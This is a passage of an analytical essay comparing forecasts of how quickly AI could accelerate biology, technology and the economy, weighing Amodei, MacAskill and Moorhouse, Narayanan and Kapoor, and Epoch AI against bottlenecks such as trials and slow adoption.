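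Anthropic warned that a pause by one company alone could happen immediately but would achieve much less than an agreed pause. It would mainly change which company was in front, and if the least careful developers caught up, everyone could be less safe. Anthropic has since delayed its next model without an agreement. This is consistent with its warning if the delay is short and the company uses the time to improve safeguards, but a much longer delay would carry the risk it described.

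Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes companies can build AI safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei does not explain how the company would know it had reached that point. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant developer joined.

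Amodei's proposed law would let public authorities block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to society, even if its developer judged the risk acceptable. They could also stop the company from training the model or using it internally.

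## Estimates for whole fields and economies

One slow step can hold up a drug for years, but biologists work on thousands of projects at once. If AI let them start ten times as many, they could make far more discoveries a year even if no single project finished sooner. A forecast for a whole field or economy therefore depends on how much of the work can be done in parallel as well as how long each piece takes.

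### Ten times as many discoveries in biology

Amodei expects powerful AI to produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the present pace. He bases this on his estimate that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year. These discoveries, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing technique CRISPR, are mostly tools for measuring or changing living things.

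He gives three reasons for thinking that more talent would make them come at least ten times as often:

1. A tiny number of researchers make most of them, and often the same people do it repeatedly. This suggests that skill matters more than long searches by trial and error.
2. Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known CRISPR since the 1980s as part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it.
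3. Successful projects often begin as afterthoughts with little money, which suggests that ingenuity is scarcer than resources.

Amodei adds that many of these discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on each other, so AI systems could pursue them at the same time.

The first and third reasons are weaker than they look. A researcher who makes one great discovery gets better students and more funding, which make a second more likely regardless of talent. And we rarely hear about the cheap, neglected projects that failed. CRISPR is better evidence because biologists mainly lacked the idea, although in the 1980s they also had no human genome sequence to tell them where to edit.

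Overall progress also depends on how fast the rest of biology moves. If major discoveries account for half of all progress and come ten times as often, while the other half continues as before, overall progress is only 5.5 times as fast. Amodei thinks nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from the major discoveries, but treatments follow only after trials.

### What a tenfold speed-up requires

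By Amdahl's law, a project can't finish ten times as fast if more than 10% of its current calendar time can't be shortened, even if the rest takes no time at all. If AI does the rest 50 times as fast, the limit falls to about 8%.

Rentosertib, Insilico's lung drug, would fail this test. A tenfold speed-up would cut its ten to eleven years of development to 12 or 13 months, but treating patients in phases 2a and 3 alone takes nearly 15 months.

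A whole field can still meet Amodei's forecast by running more projects at once, even if each one takes as long as before. Suppose every major discovery requires three years of experiments that nobody can shorten, and biologists start one project a year. If agents start ten a year instead, the extra discoveries start to arrive after three years, and the field makes about 70 in a decade instead of ten. In the first five years it makes only about 20 instead of five, so the five-year version of the forecast is harder to meet. If each discovery depends on the one before, the field can make at most three in a decade, however many agents there are.

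Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, because researchers have to repeat experiments some minimum number of times to learn what they can't deduce. He must therefore believe that a century of biology contains no long chain of discoveries that each depend on the one before. If the longest chain has ten discoveries, each can take an average of one year to fit into his ten-year forecast, or six months to fit into five years. Nobody has measured how long the longest chain is.

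Researchers could also redesign the slow steps. Amodei thinks clinical trials take a long time mainly because most drugs barely work, so companies need large trials to detect any benefit. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. If rentosertib had three times the effect assumed in its phase 3 trial, the trial would need about 36 patients instead of 320, and the same hospitals could enrol them in two months instead of 19. But each patient would still need a year of treatment, unless the benefit also appeared sooner.

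Amodei's example of a fast trial is the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which regulators approved in nine months and, he thinks, could have approved in about two. The nine-month approval was possible partly because the virus was spreading so quickly that enough people in the trials caught it within months. Trials of treatments for a disease that scars the lungs over several years don't have this advantage.

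His forecast allows about a year for developing a drug and assumes a few attempts will be enough. It is most plausible for new research tools, which biologists can often test on cells within weeks. It would hold for approved treatments only if the drugs worked much better and faster than most do today.

### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that a century of technological progress will more likely than not take less than ten years once AI systems can collectively do almost all the thinking that research requires. They expect AI to reach that level within two decades, and possibly within a few years.

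MacAskill and Moorhouse measure research effort by the number of human researchers who would be needed to do the same thinking. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They calculate the growth of AI research effort by multiplying two trends. The computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls to about a tenth each year. AI research effort therefore grows about 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400%, which is about 600 times the human growth rate.

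Allowing for duplicated work and for the fact that researchers find the easier ideas first, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort has to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress. (It is a coincidence that this number matches the previous one.)

A rough check gives a similar answer. At 4% a year, human effort grows 50-fold over a century, and in their model all of that growth is needed to keep progress steady as ideas get harder to find. Making the same progress ten times as fast would take at least another tenfold increase in effort, or 500-fold growth in total. With the pessimistic parallelization exponent of 0.4 that Greenblatt used, it would take about 16,000-fold growth.

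Both figures are far below what MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. In their conservative scenario, the largest training runs stop growing and AI doesn't set off a feedback loop in its own software. Even so, once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold over a decade.

They agree that experiments, equipment and drug trials would slow research, and allow for this by raising the required growth in research effort to 10,000-fold. They give three reasons why these delays probably won't prevent a century of progress in a decade. First, progress is an average over many fields, so mathematics and computer science can make up for slower ones. Second, with so much thinking available, researchers would design every experiment extremely well, and companies would build more laboratories and robots. Third, AI researchers could train in ways that no person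 can, for example by spending the equivalent of a million years on one new area of mathematics.

The first reason depends on how people count progress. Suppose mathematics and laboratory science each account for half of progress, and mathematics goes 19 times as fast while laboratory science doesn't speed up at all. Progress is then ten times as fast on average. But a product that used to spend half its development time in each would be developed only 1.9 times as fast. It would also be odd to call something a century of progress if it left out medicine, since the last century's progress included penicillin and the contraceptive pill.

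The allowance for experiments is a bigger problem because it assumes that ten times as much thinking can make up for the experiments researchers can't run. In Jones and Tonetti's weak-links formula, even unlimited thinking might not be enough. If the physical side of research stayed the same, infinitely productive thinking would raise research output tenfold only if thinking made up a large enough share of research costs. The required share is 54% when the elasticity of substitution is 0.75, 90% when it is 0.5, and 99.5% when it is 0.3.

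MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast therefore holds only if thinking can replace experiments fairly easily or the physical side of research also grows very fast. They expect AI systems to direct people who move into laboratory work, and robots to take over later. This could happen within a decade, but the forecast then depends on how fast companies can build laboratories and robots, not just on how fast AI can think.

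Anthropic's experience suggests caution about turning effort into progress, since its 30,000 agents have not yet brought a sustained doubling in its pace.

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect people's decisions to keep up either. At ten times the pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They compare faster technological progress to a world where technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

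### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much slower change. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world as other powerful technologies have, through people and organisations that take time to adapt.

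The invention of a technology, its application in products and its adoption by users are separate steps. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates them with legal software. Creating a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is application, and persuading law firms everywhere to use the tool is adoption.

Narayanan's slides about the essay summarise the limits on each stage. Invention slows when researchers crowd around the same popular ideas. Application is slow because a model that can do something often can't do it reliably enough for a product. Passing the bar exam, for example, doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's everyday work. Adoption takes longest because people have to learn to use the product safely, and then companies have to reorganise and lawmakers have to change the rules.

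Slow adoption can also hold back invention. Narayanan thinks AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. Reed similarly argues that AI companies can't simulate their customers.

Narayanan's main historical example is the electrification of factories. Early factory owners mostly replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged their buildings around many small motors.

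Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that AI usually speeds up parts of a job that weren't the bottleneck, because earlier software had already made them fast. Regulation and other outside constraints often keep the real bottlenecks in place. For example, air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

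The guide also warns against confusing access with use. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. The forecast is that AI's effects will be gradual even if its capabilities keep improving quickly, so rapid progress doesn't contradict it.

Narayanan has since become more explicit about what could prove the forecast wrong. In 2025, he and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI improved itself, and admitted only in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), he said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. He still doesn't think anything a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan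 on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), he still expects the effects to take decades, not months or years.

The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a slow start doesn't show that AI will continue to behave like past technologies. The objection is fair, because people had to redesign factories around electric motors, whereas AI agents may be able to plan a company's reorganisation, rewrite its software and train its staff themselves. That would speed up adoption where the work of adapting causes the delay, but not where courts, regulators or nervous customers do.

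### Research or ordinary work?

Amodei, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest changes to come through research. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that research matters less to the economy than they assume. Output per hour worked in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Epoch attributes only 0.4 percentage points of this, about a fifth, to public and private research and development. About half came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

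If AI made research contribute ten times as much to growth and changed nothing else, research's contribution would rise from 0.4 to 4 percentage points. Output per hour would then grow by 5.5% a year, less than three times as fast as before, and would double in about 13 years instead of 37.

Epoch AI expects far more from automating ordinary work than from automating research, since the American economy spends about 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour. A much larger economy could then invest more in equipment and improve its methods in many ways besides formal research. Epoch thinks the economy could eventually grow ten times as fast as it does today, or faster.

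Automating work broadly could produce faster growth than automating research alone, but it would take longer to begin, because AI would first need to do many kinds of work, including physical work. Epoch also doubts that AI will take over research first. It lists 14 tasks of medical scientists and judges that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. By the time AI could do all 14, it would probably have automated many jobs that are more routine, so people would see several disruptive waves of automation before science sped up dramatically.

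Medical research still fits this description, but other research has moved faster than Epoch's order suggests. By late 2026, agents were solving open problems in mathematics and leading a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, while most American firms didn't use AI.

Epoch's figures also measure economic output, which leaves out much of the value of research. A cheap pill that prevented Alzheimer's disease might add little to measured productivity, but many people would still consider it the most important result of the decade.

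### How quickly firms are adopting AI

The share of American firms telling the Census Bureau that they used AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August. If the share keeps rising by four points every eight months, half of all firms will use AI by early 2031. If it instead keeps growing by the same percentage, half will use it by spring 2029.

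Most of this use is probably light. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a global PwC survey in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents daily. The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* cites a National Bureau of Economic Research survey in which 80% of firms said AI had not affected their productivity or employment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2026 that the spread of AI felt "surprisingly slow".

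In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their profits stayed at 37%. Some of the benefits may come later, after companies have reorganised, as happened with electricity. Others may never show up in profits, because competitors adopt the same tools and lower their prices.

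These surveys support Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast for existing firms, but they may provide little evidence about new firms built around agents from the start. An established bakery chain has to move its recipes, orders and accounts out of old software, renegotiate contracts and retrain its staff. A new chain can let agents handle most of the office work from its first day and hire only the people it needs.

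A few firms of this kind could change a market while the average firm barely changes. If they start with 0.1% of sales and triple their share every year, they would have less than 3% after three years and 24% after five. Existing firms would then have to adapt faster or lose their customers. At first, the new firms would barely show up in a survey that counts firms, because a large automated company counts the same as a corner shop.

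But new firms still face many of the same delays. The new bakery's dough also rests for twelve hours, and customers have to discover its bread. A new bank needs a licence, a new drug company has to run trials, and a new law firm needs clients who trust it. Software firms should be the easiest to start this way, but total use did not rise with the extra apps that Demirer and colleagues counted.

Slow adoption is therefore a poor guide to the future in markets where a new firm can quickly serve customers without anyone's permission, but a much better one in medicine, banking and government.

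### The forecasts compared

These forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Scientists could make a century's worth of discoveries in ten years while offices, farms and governments take decades to use them. Amodei expects medicine to be an exception, because people usually adopt a new treatment once it exists.

The forecasts also start at different times. Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI exists, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade begins when AI matches human research effort. Adoption figures from 2026 therefore can't refute either forecast. Greenblatt's factor of 20 for AI research applies only once AI does all of that research.

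| Forecast | What speeds up | By how much | Over what period | Main limit | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Biology and medicine | About 10 times | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives | Experiments that must follow one another | Five years after powerful AI arrives, biologists still make about one major discovery a year |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Technology, averaged over all fields | At least 10 times | The decade after AI matches human research effort | Experiments and equipment | Research effort grows 10,000-fold, but technology advances only two or three times as fast |
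| Greenblatt | Algorithms for AI | About 20 times | A year in which AI does all AI research | Compute for experiments | AI does all the research, but algorithms improve only two or three times as fast |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI's effects on work and society | Comparable to electricity; no single figure | Decades | Learning, reorganisation and law | Within three years, most large firms rebuild their work around agents and productivity jumps |
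| Epoch AI | The whole economy | Growth perhaps 10 times as fast, or more | Several years to decades | Tasks that AI can't yet do, including physical work | AI transforms most sciences while ordinary jobs remain largely unautomated |
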